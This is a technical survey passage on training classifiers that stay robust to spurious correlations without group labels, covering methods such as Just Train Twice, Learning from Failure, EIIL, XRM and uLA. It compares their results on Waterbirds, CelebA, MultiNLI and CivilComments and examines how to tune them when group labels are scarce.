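The share of waterbirds on land rises about fourteenfold, and the background becomes nearly useless as a shortcut. In the original data, waterbirds appear in 85% of images with a water background and under 2% of those with a land background. After upweighting, the figures are 68% and 56%. Waterbirds are now the majority on both backgrounds, so a network that used only the background could do no better than always predicting "waterbird".

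More than half of the images in the error set are waterbirds on water, even though their background matches their class. Liu and colleagues suspect class imbalance. Only 23% of the training images show waterbirds, so a network whose training stops early tends to predict "landbird". Consistent with this, the first network misclassified 13% of the waterbirds on water but only about 0.1% of the landbirds on land.

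This lean also limits a theoretical result in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*. Suppose the first network predicts the spurious attribute instead of the class, except with a small probability ε, and that the attribute matches the class in a share ρ of the data. The share of the error set that comes from the rare, mismatched groups is then

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}{\varepsilon\rho + (1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}$$

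For Waterbirds, with ρ = 0.95 and an assumed ε of 0.02, the formula gives the two rare groups a 72% share of the error set. Their actual share in Just Train Twice was only about 46%. The formula assumes that both classes behave alike, but the first network misclassified 87.5% of the waterbirds on land and only about 37% of the landbirds on water.

The next table covers all four benchmarks. Recall and precision are for the group with the lowest ERM accuracy, and the last column can be calculated from the others.

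| Benchmark | *T* (epochs) | λ | Recall | Precision | Group's share before | Group's share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60 | 100 | 87.5% | 19.1% | 1.2% | 16% |
| CelebA | 1 | 50 | 94.7% | 9.4% | 0.9% | 8% |
| MultiNLI | 2 | 6 | 67.1% | 2.2% | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| CivilComments | 2 | 6 | 96.9% | 7.8% | 0.9% | 3.4% |

On MultiNLI, the error set isolates the worst group poorly. It contains about 30% of the training data, and the worst group (neutral sentence pairs with a negation word) is only 2.2 times as common in it as in the full training set. Many sentence pairs are hard for reasons unrelated to negation, and the first model misclassifies those too.

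On CivilComments, the error set was almost identical to the set of toxic comments. Toxic comments were about 8.5 times as common in it as in the training data, whichever identity they mentioned, while non-toxic comments were nearly absent. The first model must have labelled almost everything non-toxic. Upweighting its mistakes therefore amounts to balancing the two classes and uses almost no information about identities. Liu and colleagues note that label balancing does about as well as group DRO on this dataset.

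### Which examples in the error set matter

In two tests on Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues changed the error set before the second training run. When they replaced each example with a random one from the same true group, worst-group accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 86.0%. Removing all the waterbirds on water instead lowered it to 80.7%. The mix of groups in the error set therefore seems to matter more than which examples represent each group.

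The swap is a weak test for the waterbirds on land, because 49 of the 56 were already in the error set, which left only seven others to swap in. It is more informative about the other groups, where most images were outside the error set.

An appendix to the same paper seems to contradict the result, but its test also changes the mixture of groups. Liu and colleagues swapped examples within two broader categories, according to whether the background matched the bird. Replacing the matched examples with random matched ones significantly lowered worst-group accuracy, and they conclude that the particular examples matter. However, the error set has about 140 matched images, nearly all of them waterbirds on water, while about 107 of 140 random matched training images would be landbirds on land. The second network would therefore lose most of the extra waterbirds, which is close to what happened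 in the removal test. Liu and colleagues mention the changed label balance as a possible cause of the drop.

The last comparison used the true group labels to upweight only the examples whose background or gender contradicts the shortcut. This reached a worst-group accuracy of 75.9% on Waterbirds and 57.2% on CelebA, well below Just Train Twice (86.7% and 81.1%). Just Train Twice did better even though most examples in its error set did not contradict the shortcut, because upweighting that set also corrected the class imbalance.

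Low precision can therefore be harmless, or even useful, if the extra examples are the right kind. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) argues more generally that recall matters more than precision, because upweighting a majority example that the network already classifies correctly does little harm. Its detection method flagged about twice as many Waterbirds images as there are minority examples, but retraining still raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%. This result comes from a single run on one dataset, where extra waterbirds help.

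Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues (2022) got a very different result on coloured digits in *Correct-N-Contrast*. They used five classes of digits, each with its own colour in 99.5% of the training images. They gave Just Train Twice an error set containing exactly the images whose colour didn't match their class, then replaced a share of the predictions behind it at random. Worst-group accuracy fell from 78.4% to 70.2% with 1% of the predictions replaced, and to 53.8% with 10% replaced.

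This is probably because mismatched images are so rare, at about 270 of 54,000. Replacing 1% of the predictions adds over 400 ordinary images to the error set and lowers its precision to below 40%. Replacing 10% lowers it to about 6%. Because the classes are roughly balanced, the extra images don't correct anything and only reinforce the colour shortcut.

### Why a moving error set does worse

An older approach also gives more weight to examples with high losses, but chooses them again at every step. It minimizes the conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which is the average loss over the worst-off fraction α of the training data:

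$$J_{\text{CVaR}}(\theta, \alpha) = \max_{q}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i\, \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i) \quad \text{with}\quad 0 \le q_i \le \frac{1}{\alpha n},\quad \sum_i q_i = 1$$

The maximum is easy to compute. *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class* (2023) explains how to sort the losses from highest to lowest and give each example the largest allowed weight until the weights add up to one. The remaining examples get no weight. In practice, training does this within each small batch. In *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020), Levy, Carmon and colleagues developed algorithms for which the number of gradient evaluations does not grow with the size of the training set. Liu and colleagues adapted the implementation by Levy, Carmon and colleagues for the comparison.

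With this method, called CVaR DRO, the average loss of any group that makes up at least a fraction α of the data cannot exceed the CVaR, because the CVaR is the average over the fraction α of examples with the highest losses. Minimizing it therefore limits the loss of every such group, including groups that nobody has thought of. But to cover the waterbirds on land, α would have to be about 0.012, and training would then ignore nearly 99% of the data at any moment. Of the values that Liu and colleagues tried on Waterbirds, 0.2 worked best, which selects 959 images. At that value, the guarantee no longer covers the 56 waterbirds on land, and even if all 56 were selected, they would make up less than 6% of the selected images.

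CVaR DRO's selection was also unstable. Just Train Twice kept nearly 90% of the waterbirds on land upweighted throughout training, while the share CVaR DRO selected fluctuated, sometimes falling to 20%. On CelebA, where the best α was the size of the smallest group, CVaR DRO selected only 13% of the blond men. On all four benchmarks, it raised worst-group accuracy over ERM by much less than Just Train Twice did.

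Liu and colleagues tested whether the changing selection was to blame by modifying Just Train Twice. During the second training run, their version periodically replaced the error set with the second network's current mistakes. They retuned all the settings for each replacement interval they tried.

| Error set refreshed every | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 epochs | 89.2% | 77.1% |
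| 20 epochs | 86.3% | 72.1% |
| 30 epochs | 91.4% | 86.8% |
| 50 epochs | 93.1% | 88.6% |

Frequently refreshing the error set clearly hurt worst-group accuracy, although refreshing every 20 epochs was worse than every 10. Refreshing every 50 epochs gave slightly higher worst-group accuracy than the standard method's 86.7%, so the results don't show that the error set must stay fixed.

Liu and colleagues leave the reason open. A likely reason is that an example loses its extra weight as soon as the network gets it right. The weight of a waterbird on land would then fall from 100 to 1 as soon as the network began to classify it by the bird, and the network could go back to relying on the background. Group DRO also changes its weights at every step, but it does so for whole groups with fixed members, so a correctly classified example keeps a high weight as long as the rest of its group has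 a high loss.

High losses can also come from wrong labels. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) points out that CVaR puts heavy weight on outliers in the training data, whereas robust statistics would reduce their influence. A fixed error set has the same weakness. If the first network correctly classifies a mislabelled landbird, the prediction counts as an error, and the image then appears a hundred times in the second training set.

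### Making the first model rely on the shortcut

All these methods assume that the first model misclassifies the examples on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, studied when that happens, using handwritten digits in ten colours, with each digit shown in its own colour in 99% of the training images. A network trained to name the digit relied on the colour, and got only 50.3% of test images right when colour and digit were unrelated. A network trained to name the colour got 99.97% of such images right, although the digit would have been an equally reliable shortcut in training. The correlation did harm only when the shortcut was easier to learn than the task.

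Where the shortcut did harm, the network learned it first. The loss on examples that fit the shortcut quickly fell to near zero, while the loss on the others rose at first and fell only later. Stopping training early can therefore separate the two kinds of examples.

Nam and colleagues did not rely on early stopping. Their method, Learning from Failure, trains two networks side by side and deliberately makes one of them biased. The biased network minimizes the generalized cross-entropy

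$$\ell_{\text{GCE}} = \frac{1 - p^{\,q}}{q}$$

where *p* is the probability it gives to the correct class and *q* is a setting between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is the ordinary gradient multiplied by *p^q*. With *q* at 0.5, an example with a *p* of 0.81 keeps 90% of its usual influence on the network, while one with a *p* of 0.04 keeps only 20%. The network thus concentrates on what it already finds easy.

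The other network uses the ordinary loss, with each example weighted by

$$W(x) = \frac{L_B(x)}{L_B(x) + L_D(x)}$$

Here *L_B* and *L_D* are the losses of the biased network and of this second, debiased network. If both have a loss of 2 on an image of a waterbird on land, the image's weight is 0.5. If the debiased network's loss then falls to 0.1, the weight rises to 0.95. The weights change at every step, as in CVaR DRO, but an example gains weight as the debiased network learns it, whereas CVaR DRO would drop it.

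The deliberate bias was essential. On the coloured digits, Learning from Failure raised accuracy from 50.3% without correction to 74.0%. When Nam and colleagues trained the first network with the ordinary loss instead, accuracy was only 49.9%. The ordinary network had partly learned the digits by the end of training, so high loss no longer identified the examples that contradicted the shortcut.

Liu and colleagues got higher worst-group accuracy from Just Train Twice than from Learning from Failure on all four benchmarks. They argue that updating two networks in alternation, as Learning from Failure does, makes training less stable. Zhang and colleagues found that Learning from Failure had a worst-group accuracy of zero on their five-class coloured digits, despite its success on the ten-class version.

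### Splitting the data where the shortcut breaks

Just Train Twice uses the first model's mistakes to weight the training examples. EIIL, introduced in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2021), uses the first model to divide the training data into two sets, called environments.

It comes from invariant learning, which normally starts with known environments, such as different hospitals, and looks for features that have the same relation to the label in each. If Φ(*x*) stands for the features of an input, the condition is

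$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \mid \Phi(x)=h,\ e_1\,] = \mathbb{E}[\,y \mid \Phi(x)=h,\ e_2\,] \quad \text{for every value } h$$

The background of a bird picture violates this condition if it goes with one class in the first environment and the other class in the second. EIIL turns the problem around by looking for the environments in which an existing model violates the condition most:

1. Train a reference model, usually with ERM.
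2. Keep this model fixed, and search for the assignment of examples to environments that maximizes the violation.
3. Keep the assignment fixed, and train a new model with group DRO or an invariant learning method, using the environments as groups.

To measure the violation, EIIL multiplies the reference model's outputs by a number *w*, set to 1, and computes how steeply the loss in each environment *e* would change if *w* changed:

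$$C(\mathbf{q}) = \left\|\, \nabla_{w}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i(e)\ \ell\big(w\,\tilde\Phi(x_i),\, y_i\big) \right\| \quad \text{at } w = 1$$

If a model judges birds by their background, a larger *w* would reduce the loss on pictures where the background matches the bird, because the model is right and could be more confident, while a smaller *w* would reduce it on mismatched pictures. These effects partly cancel when the two kinds of picture are mixed, so separating them gives a steep slope in both environments.

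The number *q_i(e)* is a soft assignment, the probability that example *i* belongs to environment *e*. Since it can take any value between 0 and 1, gradient ascent can adjust it gradually. With two environments, the search adjusts one number per training example, a small total compared with the millions of parameters in the network.

Creager and colleagues prove that if the reference model relies only on a spurious attribute, the split that most violates the condition puts examples whose attribute agrees with the label in one environment and the rest in the other. This is not guaranteed if the model uses a mixture of features. On Waterbirds, both rare groups still ended up mostly in the same environment, and group DRO on the two environments raised worst-group accuracy by about 18 points over ERM. The split worked better when the reference model had not finished training.

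The gradient search was too slow on CivilComments, a much larger dataset, so Creager and colleagues instead sorted the comments into bins by the reference model's confidence and separated the two classes within each bin. This split the model's correct predictions from its incorrect ones, so on this dataset EIIL used the same kind of information as Just Train Twice. The remaining difference is that group DRO adjusts the balance between the two sets during training, while Just Train Twice fixes it in advance with λ.

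A further experiment varied how much the reference model relied on the shortcut. The task was to sort coloured digits into two classes after some of the labels had been flipped. When 25% of the labels were wrong, the digit's shape predicted the training label 75% of the time and its colour 85%. ERM therefore learned the colour, and on test data where the colour correlation was reversed, EIIL reached 68.4% accuracy, compared with 13.8% for ERM. When fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, shape became the better predictor. ERM then did well, and EIIL failed because it split the data by shape, the feature the classifier should have used. With a hand-coded colour classifier as the reference model, EIIL did well at every noise level.

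### Pairing examples by the first model's predictions

In Correct-n-Contrast, Zhang and colleagues use the first model's prediction as a guess at the spurious attribute. If the model classifies a picture as a waterbird, they treat the background as water, whatever the bird's true label. They then train a second network with contrastive learning, which pulls the features of some pairs of examples together and pushes others apart.

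For each example, called the anchor, it samples positives, which have the same class as the anchor but a different first-model prediction, and negatives, which have a different class but the same prediction. For a waterbird on water, a typical positive is a waterbird on land and a typical negative is a landbird on water. The network learns to represent the anchor close to the positives and far from the negatives, which requires it to ignore the background and use the bird. It trains on this contrastive loss and a classification loss together, with a setting that balances the two.

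Zhang and colleagues prove a bound on the gap between a class's worst-group loss and its average loss. The gap is at most a constant times the average distance between the features of same-class examples with different spurious attributes, plus a term that shrinks as the smallest group grows. Features that don't depend on the background reduce this distance, which limits how much higher the rare group's loss can be than the class average.

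The first model's predictions account for nearly all of the gain. When Zhang and colleagues chose partners by class alone, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 62.3%, about the same as with ERM, compared with 88.5% under the full sampling rule. In the coloured-digit test, the method was also less sensitive to errors than Just Train Twice. Its accuracy fell from 80.6% to 76.5% when 1% of the predictions were random.

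They report that the first model guessed the spurious attribute correctly for 94.7% of the Waterbirds images and 84.0% of the CelebA images, as evidence that the guesses need not be perfect. If the Waterbirds figure refers to the training set, it is less impressive than it looks, because the background matches the bird in 95% of those images. A model that recognised every bird and ignored the background would score 95%, and the first model in Just Train Twice would score about 94.5%, judging by its error set. Accuracy on the 240 mismatched images matters more, and the overall figure barely reflects it.

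### Learning the groups during training

Two other methods revise their groups as the classifier learns, but avoid the instability of constantly refreshing an error set. *AGRO* (Paranjape, Dasigi and colleagues, 2022) trains a second, small network, the grouper, alongside the classifier. The grouper gives each example a probability of belonging to each of several groups. The classifier minimizes the loss of the worst groups, as in group DRO, then the grouper changes the assignments to maximize that loss, and these two steps repeat.

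The grouper assigns examples to groups by their features, so it cannot pick out difficult examples one by one. The features are the example's label, its embeddings from a general-purpose network and from one trained on the task, and a first model's predicted probabilities. To get informative mistakes on the training data, Paranjape and colleagues split it into several parts and predict each part with a model trained on the others, instead of using early stopping. The grouper starts from clusters found by Domino, the slice discovery method, because a random start can put every example in the same group.

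On MultiNLI, accuracy on contradictions rose as components were added one at a time. ERM reached 74.0%, and group DRO on Domino's clusters reached 76.8%. Adversarial grouping raised this to 79.2%, and adding the general-purpose embeddings raised it to 80.6%. People could also partly recognise the groups. When shown four members of a group and two further examples, only one of which belonged to it, they chose correctly 70.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One group contained neutral sentence pairs with words such as "only" and "solely", a pattern that nobody had specified in advance.

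Using an error set may help less when the pretrained network is stronger. In the same study, ERM with a newer image network correctly classified 90.2% of the waterbirds on land, while Just Train Twice reached 83.5%. Just Train Twice also did worse than ERM on the main rare groups in MultiNLI and CivilComments, though much better on blond men in CelebA. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of network strength, however, because Paranjape and colleagues chose the settings without the group labels that Just Train Twice needs.

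The neural classification tree from *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* starts with one output per class. After a round of training, each output splits into an "easy" one for examples the network classified correctly and a "hard" one for those it got wrong. The network then trains to predict these finer labels, so it has to distinguish easy waterbirds from hard waterbirds as well as from landbirds. Further rounds can split the outputs again. For a new picture, the highest-scoring output determines the prediction.

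Each round first trains only the new outputs and then the whole network, with an extra loss that preserves the previous round's predictions. The method merges hard outputs with too few examples back into their easy counterparts. To decide when to stop splitting, it divides the validation set into the four groups that the first split predicts (for a two-class task) and tracks the lowest accuracy among them. It stops if that accuracy falls below its best earlier value by more than sampling error would explain. This stopping rule needs no true group labels.

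After one split on Waterbirds, the hard landbird output captured 82.2% of the landbirds on water, and the hard waterbird output captured 74.4% of the waterbirds on land. These figures measure recall, and precision may be much lower. The easy landbird output captured 92.3% of the landbirds on land, but the 7.7% it missed would be about 270 training images, more than the 184 landbirds on water. The paper acknowledges that when the easy class is too large, its examples can outnumber the true minority in a hard branch.

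Isolating a group did not always improve accuracy on it. In the digit dataset with few eights, the hard output captured 71.4% of the eights, but worst-group accuracy was 93.7%, against ERM's 93.9%. On the skin lesions, it captured 47.3% of the benign images without a coloured patch, and the AUC for those images rose only from 0.922 to 0.924. The tree did much better on Waterbirds and CelebA, where ERM's errors come mainly from the shortcut.

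## Tuning without labelled groups

Most of the methods described so far train without group labels but still use them to choose settings. To see how much this matters, Liu and colleagues tuned three of these methods by average validation accuracy instead of worst-group validation accuracy. The table gives the worst-group test accuracy under each tuning rule.

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for average | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group |
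|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| Just Train Twice | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

When tuned without group labels, Just Train Twice lost 24 points of worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 40 on CelebA. That put it below ERM, which scored 72.6% and 47.2% in the same study, although ERM's settings were chosen using group labels. Some of this loss does not come from inferring groups, since ERM and group DRO also lost about 15 points when tuned without group labels in tests by Idrissi and colleagues.

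Average accuracy is a poor criterion for tuning because raising worst-group accuracy usually lowers the average. On CelebA, Just Train Twice has an average accuracy of 88.0%, compared with 95.6% for ERM, so tuning for the highest average tends to reject the settings that improve worst-group accuracy. Liu and colleagues observed that it typically selects a weaker ℓ2 penalty and longer training. Both changes let the network fit more of its training set, which leaves fewer misclassified examples for the method to upweight.

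### How many labels are enough

The validation set can be much smaller than the training set. Liu and colleagues kept only a fraction of the validation set, chose the settings again and measured worst-group accuracy on the full test set.

| Share of validation set kept | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| All | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| One fifth | 84.0% | 81.1% |
| One tenth | 86.9% | 81.1% |
| One twentieth | 76.0% | 82.2% |

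One tenth of the Waterbirds validation set is 119 images, and one twentieth of the CelebA set is 993. The original table's caption says the drop at one twentieth occurs on CelebA, but it occurs on Waterbirds in both the table's numbers and the paper's text.

One twentieth of the Waterbirds set is about 60 images. If waterbirds are as common there as in the training set, only about seven of the 60 show waterbirds on land, and a single image changes that group's accuracy by 14 points. The CelebA subset would have contained eight or nine blond men, which is hardly a better basis for tuning, so its good result may be partly due to luck.

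The figure of 119 also depends on the makeup of the Waterbirds validation set. Half of its waterbirds are on land, so 119 images include about 14 from the rarest group. A random sample of 119 images with the same mixture as the training data would include one or two, and a developer would have to label about 1,200 images to find 14. The developer also has to know which attribute to label, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge may be difficult in real applications.

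### Choosing by clusters or by classes

One option is to tune on the inferred groups. GEORGE chooses its final model by accuracy on the worst cluster in the validation set. On Waterbirds, this gave a worst-group accuracy of 76.2%, compared with 83.8% when choosing by the true groups. Sohoni and colleagues also used cluster accuracy on a validation set with a larger share of the rare groups, which gave 83.3%.

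The mixture of groups affects what the clusters contain. In the training data, waterbirds on land made up 19% of the cluster that best matched them. If half of the waterbirds in the validation set are on land, a cluster that captures the same share of each group as in training would be 81% waterbirds on land. Accuracy on that cluster would be close to accuracy on the true group.

Class labels are an even simpler substitute, since every classification dataset has them. Yang and colleagues tested this in a benchmark of 20 methods on 12 datasets: six of photographs, three of chest X-rays, two of text and one of clinical notes. The methods include ERM, group DRO, Just Train Twice, last-layer retraining and several techniques for rare classes.

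For each method and dataset, Yang and colleagues tried 16 random combinations of settings, picked the best on the validation set and repeated the training with three random seeds. They did this with group labels for both training and validation data, for validation data alone, and for neither. When the training data had no group labels, methods that need groups used the classes instead.

They also tested criteria for deciding when to stop training. Each criterion picks the point in a training run where some validation measure is best. The table shows how many points lower worst-group test accuracy is at that point than at the best possible choice, averaged over the six datasets featured in the main text and over all twelve.

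| Stop when the validation data show the | Cost, six datasets | Cost, all twelve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest worst-class accuracy | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Highest mean of the class accuracies | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| Smallest difference between class accuracies | 2.7 | 5.5 |
| Highest worst-class F1 score | 5.1 | 4.5 |
| Highest overall AUC | 8.4 | 6.7 |
| Highest overall accuracy | 15.0 | 10.2 |

Worst-class accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any class, was the best tuning criterion on 10 of the 12 datasets. Selecting for the smallest difference between classes is riskier. It lost 27 points on NICO++, a photo collection with 60 classes, presumably because a model that does equally badly on every class also has a small difference.

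These losses come only from choosing when to stop training. When Yang and colleagues used worst-class accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy to choose the settings as well, the average loss across the methods was less than two points.

Worst-class accuracy works well as a tuning criterion when a model does poorly on a whole class, as often happens when the class is rare, but it is much less sensitive to a small group within a class. About 6% of the blond people in CelebA are men, so a 10-point gain on blond men raises accuracy on the blond class by only 0.6 points. In the Waterbirds validation set, half of the waterbirds are on land, so a 10-point gain on those birds would raise the class accuracy by 5 points. Tuning with this criterion lost 5.0 points on CelebA and 0.8 on Waterbirds, which fits this explanation. If the Waterbirds validation set had the same mix of groups as the training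 set, the class accuracy would rise by only half a point.

Tuning by worst-class accuracy did not make Just Train Twice reliably better than ERM. Without any group labels, its worst-group accuracy in the benchmark was 71.2% on Waterbirds and 48.3% on CelebA, compared with 69.1% and 57.6% for ERM. The selection criterion may not be the only reason for the low CelebA score. The benchmark trained the first network on CelebA for at least 6,000 steps, which is more than two passes through the data at any batch size in its search. Liu and colleagues had found that one pass worked best.

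### Scoring the inferred groups directly

All these criteria apply to the final classifier, which makes tuning slow. Comparing 20 ways of inferring the groups, each with 16 settings for the second network, takes 320 training runs.

In *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023) compared eight methods on five image datasets, training more than 5,000 models. They report that evaluating the quality of the inferred groups directly cuts the computing time for model selection by a factor of about 100, because a developer can reject a bad grouping before training a classifier on it. This evaluation may still require labels. Measuring an inferred group's precision or recall, for example, requires true group labels for at least some examples.

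Settings still need careful selection. Joshi and colleagues found that a poor choice can reduce worst-group accuracy by over 70%, even when all the candidates come from sensible ranges. The choice also gets harder as the number of groups grows, because one combination of settings has to suit several weak groups at once. Averaged over the methods, the gap between average and worst-group accuracy was at most 5 points on datasets with four groups, but 18 points on one with 16. Joshi and colleagues mainly attribute the larger gap to model selection, but the datasets also differ in other ways.

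### XRM: two networks that copy each other's mistakes

A first network's mistakes reveal the rare groups only if it stops training at the right time. *Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2024) reports that an earlier method based on mistakes reached 79% on Waterbirds with ideal stopping and 68% without it. Finding the right moment normally takes a group-labelled validation set. The paper's method, cross-risk minimization (XRM), avoids the need for one by evaluating each training example with a network that did not train on it. It also changes some of the training labels to make the networks rely more on the shortcut.

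1. Create two classifiers of the same design, called twins. Assign each training example to one of them at random. That twin trains on the example, and the other holds it out.
2. Run both twins on all the training examples, and update each twin on its own half. The loss gives every class equal weight.
3. For each example, take the prediction of the twin that holds it out. With a probability that depends on that twin's confidence, replace the example's training label with the predicted class.
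4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until training converges.
5. Assign every example to a group by comparing both twins' predictions with its original label.

The probability of replacing a label in step 3 is

$$P(\text{flip}) = \left(p - \frac{1}{K}\right)\cdot\frac{K}{K-1}$$

where *K* is the number of classes and *p* is the probability that the twin gives to its predicted class. With two classes, this is simply 2*p* − 1. An untrained twin gives each class a probability of about 0.5, so almost no labels flip at the start. A prediction with a *p* of 0.6 replaces the label 20% of the time, and one with a *p* of 0.95 does so 90% of the time. If the prediction matches the current label, nothing changes. A label that has flipped can also flip back later.

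Suppose twin A trains on a picture of a waterbird on land, and twin B, which has learned to rely on the background, classifies it as a landbird with a *p* of 0.95. The label will probably become "landbird". The picture now fits the background shortcut, so twin A no longer learns from it to use the bird. Twin A therefore relies more on the background and makes more confident mistakes on twin B's half of the data, which changes twin B's labels in turn. Pezeshki and colleagues call this an echo chamber.

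Ideal twins would classify every common example correctly and every rare one incorrectly, so their worst-group accuracy would be zero. Twins trained with ERM would get roughly half of the rare examples right, which would spread the rare groups across both sides of the split. Pezeshki and colleagues report that the method needs both the held-out predictions and the label flips to work well.

On Waterbirds, almost all the label flips were in the two rare groups, and the number of flips levelled off as training converged, so there was no need to stop at a particular moment. The design of the twins may also have helped, because for the image datasets each twin was only a linear classifier on the frozen features of a pretrained network, which limits how much it can memorise. This design also makes XRM fast. One run on Waterbirds took 10 minutes, while an earlier method, Learning to Split, took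 20 hours on the same type of graphics card.

#### Choosing settings by counting flips

XRM has its own settings, such as the learning rate and batch size. Pezeshki and colleagues try 10 random combinations and keep the one that leaves the most training labels different from the originals at the end of training. They discard any combination that makes the twins misclassify an entire class.

The reasoning is that each flipped label marks a confident mistake on a held-out example, and that such mistakes come from the shortcut. On Waterbirds, the share of flipped labels correlated strongly with the final classifier's worst-group accuracy. In a search over learning rates and ℓ2 penalties, the setting with the most flips led to 87.3% worst-group accuracy, but quite different settings did nearly as well.

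Confident held-out mistakes can also come from wrong labels. If someone has labelled a picture of a landbird as a waterbird, a good classifier that has not trained on the picture will contradict the label. Pezeshki and colleagues note that an earlier method, CrossSplit, uses two networks and a similar signal to deal with wrong labels. In a dataset with many labelling errors, the setting with the most flips might therefore be the best at finding those errors.

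#### Labelling training and validation data with the same rule

Once the twins have finished training, XRM assigns each example to one of two environments with what Pezeshki and colleagues call the cross-mistake formula:

$$e(x, y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } f^a(x) \neq y \ \text{ or } \ f^b(x) \neq y \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here *f^a*(*x*) and *f^b*(*x*) are the classes the twins predict, and *y* is the original label. An example goes in environment 1 if either twin misclassifies it. Each training example has at least one prediction from a twin that did not train on it. Neither twin has trained on the validation examples, so the same rule works there too.

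The formula needs the original training labels, but the short program in the paper's appendix overwrites them during training and then gives the formula the overwritten ones. An example whose label had flipped would then appear to be correctly classified, which would hide the examples that XRM is meant to find. Keeping a copy of the original labels for the formula avoids this.

Combining the two environments with the classes gives two inferred groups per class, however many true groups there are. These groups may not match any grouping a person would choose. On PACS, a collection of pictures in several styles, the split partly separated houses by style but put all the dogs in the same environment.

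Because the validation examples now have inferred groups too, a developer can train group DRO on the inferred training groups and choose the settings that give the highest accuracy on the worst inferred validation group. True group labels are needed only for the final test. This procedure reached 88.1% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, compared with 86.5% for group DRO with human group labels in the same study.

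ERM provides a separate test of how useful XRM's groups are for tuning. It does not use groups in training, so they can affect only the choice of settings and stopping point. The table gives ERM's worst-group test accuracy for three ways of making that choice.

| Dataset | Worst-class accuracy | Worst XRM group | Worst true group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 66.4% | 66.4% | 66.4% |
| CelebA | 54.3% | 58.6% | 55.1% |
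| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 69.1% | 72.0% |
| CivilComments | 67.2% | 64.7% | 74.0% |
| Mean of seven datasets | 58.3% | 60.1% | 60.8% |

True labels helped by only 2.5 points on average, and XRM's groups provided most of that benefit. On CivilComments, where true labels helped most, XRM's groups did worse than the class labels, and the results varied widely between runs.

### A self-supervised network as the reference

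XRM biases its reference networks by changing their labels. *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues, 2023) introduces unsupervised logit adjustment (uLA), which instead limits how much the reference network can learn from the labels.

1. Pretrain a network on the training images without any labels, using self-supervised learning. The version in the main experiments teaches the network to give similar features to two altered copies of the same image and different features to different images.
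2. Freeze the network and fit a linear classifier to its features, using the class labels. This simple classifier tends to pick up the shortcut, so its predictions can stand in for the spurious attribute.
3. Estimate how often each true class goes with each of these predictions.
4. Train a second network, starting from the pretrained one, with a correction based on those frequencies.
5. Remove the correction when using the second network on new images.

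The correction changes the second network's probabilities to

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) \propto \exp\Big(h_\theta(x)_y + \eta \log \hat p\big(y \mid \hat y_{\text{bias}}(x)\big)\Big)$$

where *h_θ*(*x*)*_y* is the network's score for class *y*, ŷ_bias(*x*) is the linear classifier's prediction and η sets the strength of the correction. With η at zero, this is ordinary ERM.

Suppose the linear classifier predicts from the background alone. In the Waterbirds training set, 85% of pictures with a water background show waterbirds. With η at 1, the correction for such a picture is log 0.85, or −0.16, for "waterbird" and log 0.15, or −1.90, for "landbird". This gives "waterbird" a lead of about 1.7 before the network contributes anything. Learning that water suggests waterbirds therefore helps the network little. If the picture shows a landbird, the network's own scores have to overcome that lead, which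 they can do only by using the bird itself.

#### The label-free validation score

The linear classifier also replaces the group labels in validation. Tsirigotis and colleagues divide the validation set by true class and by the linear classifier's prediction, which gives *K*² cells for *K* classes. They then average the second network's accuracy over the cells:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{K^2} \sum_{y,\, \hat y_{\text{bias}}} \text{accuracy on } S_{y,\, \hat y_{\text{bias}}}$$

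Here *S* is the set of validation examples in a cell. If the linear classifier relies on the background, the cell of waterbirds it classifies as landbirds will contain mostly waterbirds on land. That cell counts as much as any other, however small it is. For tasks with few classes, such as Waterbirds and CelebA, Tsirigotis and colleagues use the lowest cell accuracy instead of the average. They compute the score after every pass through the data and use it to choose the settings and decide when to stop training.

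The score only works if the reference classifier makes the right mistakes. If it predicted every class correctly, the cells for mismatched examples would be empty, and the score would measure little more than ordinary accuracy. The pretraining therefore does not use class labels. In a test on small photographs with artificial corruptions, Tsirigotis and colleagues trained models with many settings and compared the validation score with the test accuracy averaged over the true groups. The correlation was 0.82 with a self-supervised reference network and 0.69 with one trained entirely on the class labels, though the confidence intervals overlapped slightly.

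The search also varies how long the reference network and its linear classifier train. Those settings can change which examples fall into each cell. Two candidates may therefore be scored on different divisions of the validation set, in which case a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a better final network.

Without group labels, uLA reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.1% on Waterbirds and 86.5% on CelebA. The Waterbirds result does not test the self-supervised step, because Tsirigotis and colleagues followed earlier studies in starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet. They did use self-supervised pretraining on CelebA. In a separate comparison on CelebA, using the linear classifier's predictions in training worked nearly as well as using the true attribute.

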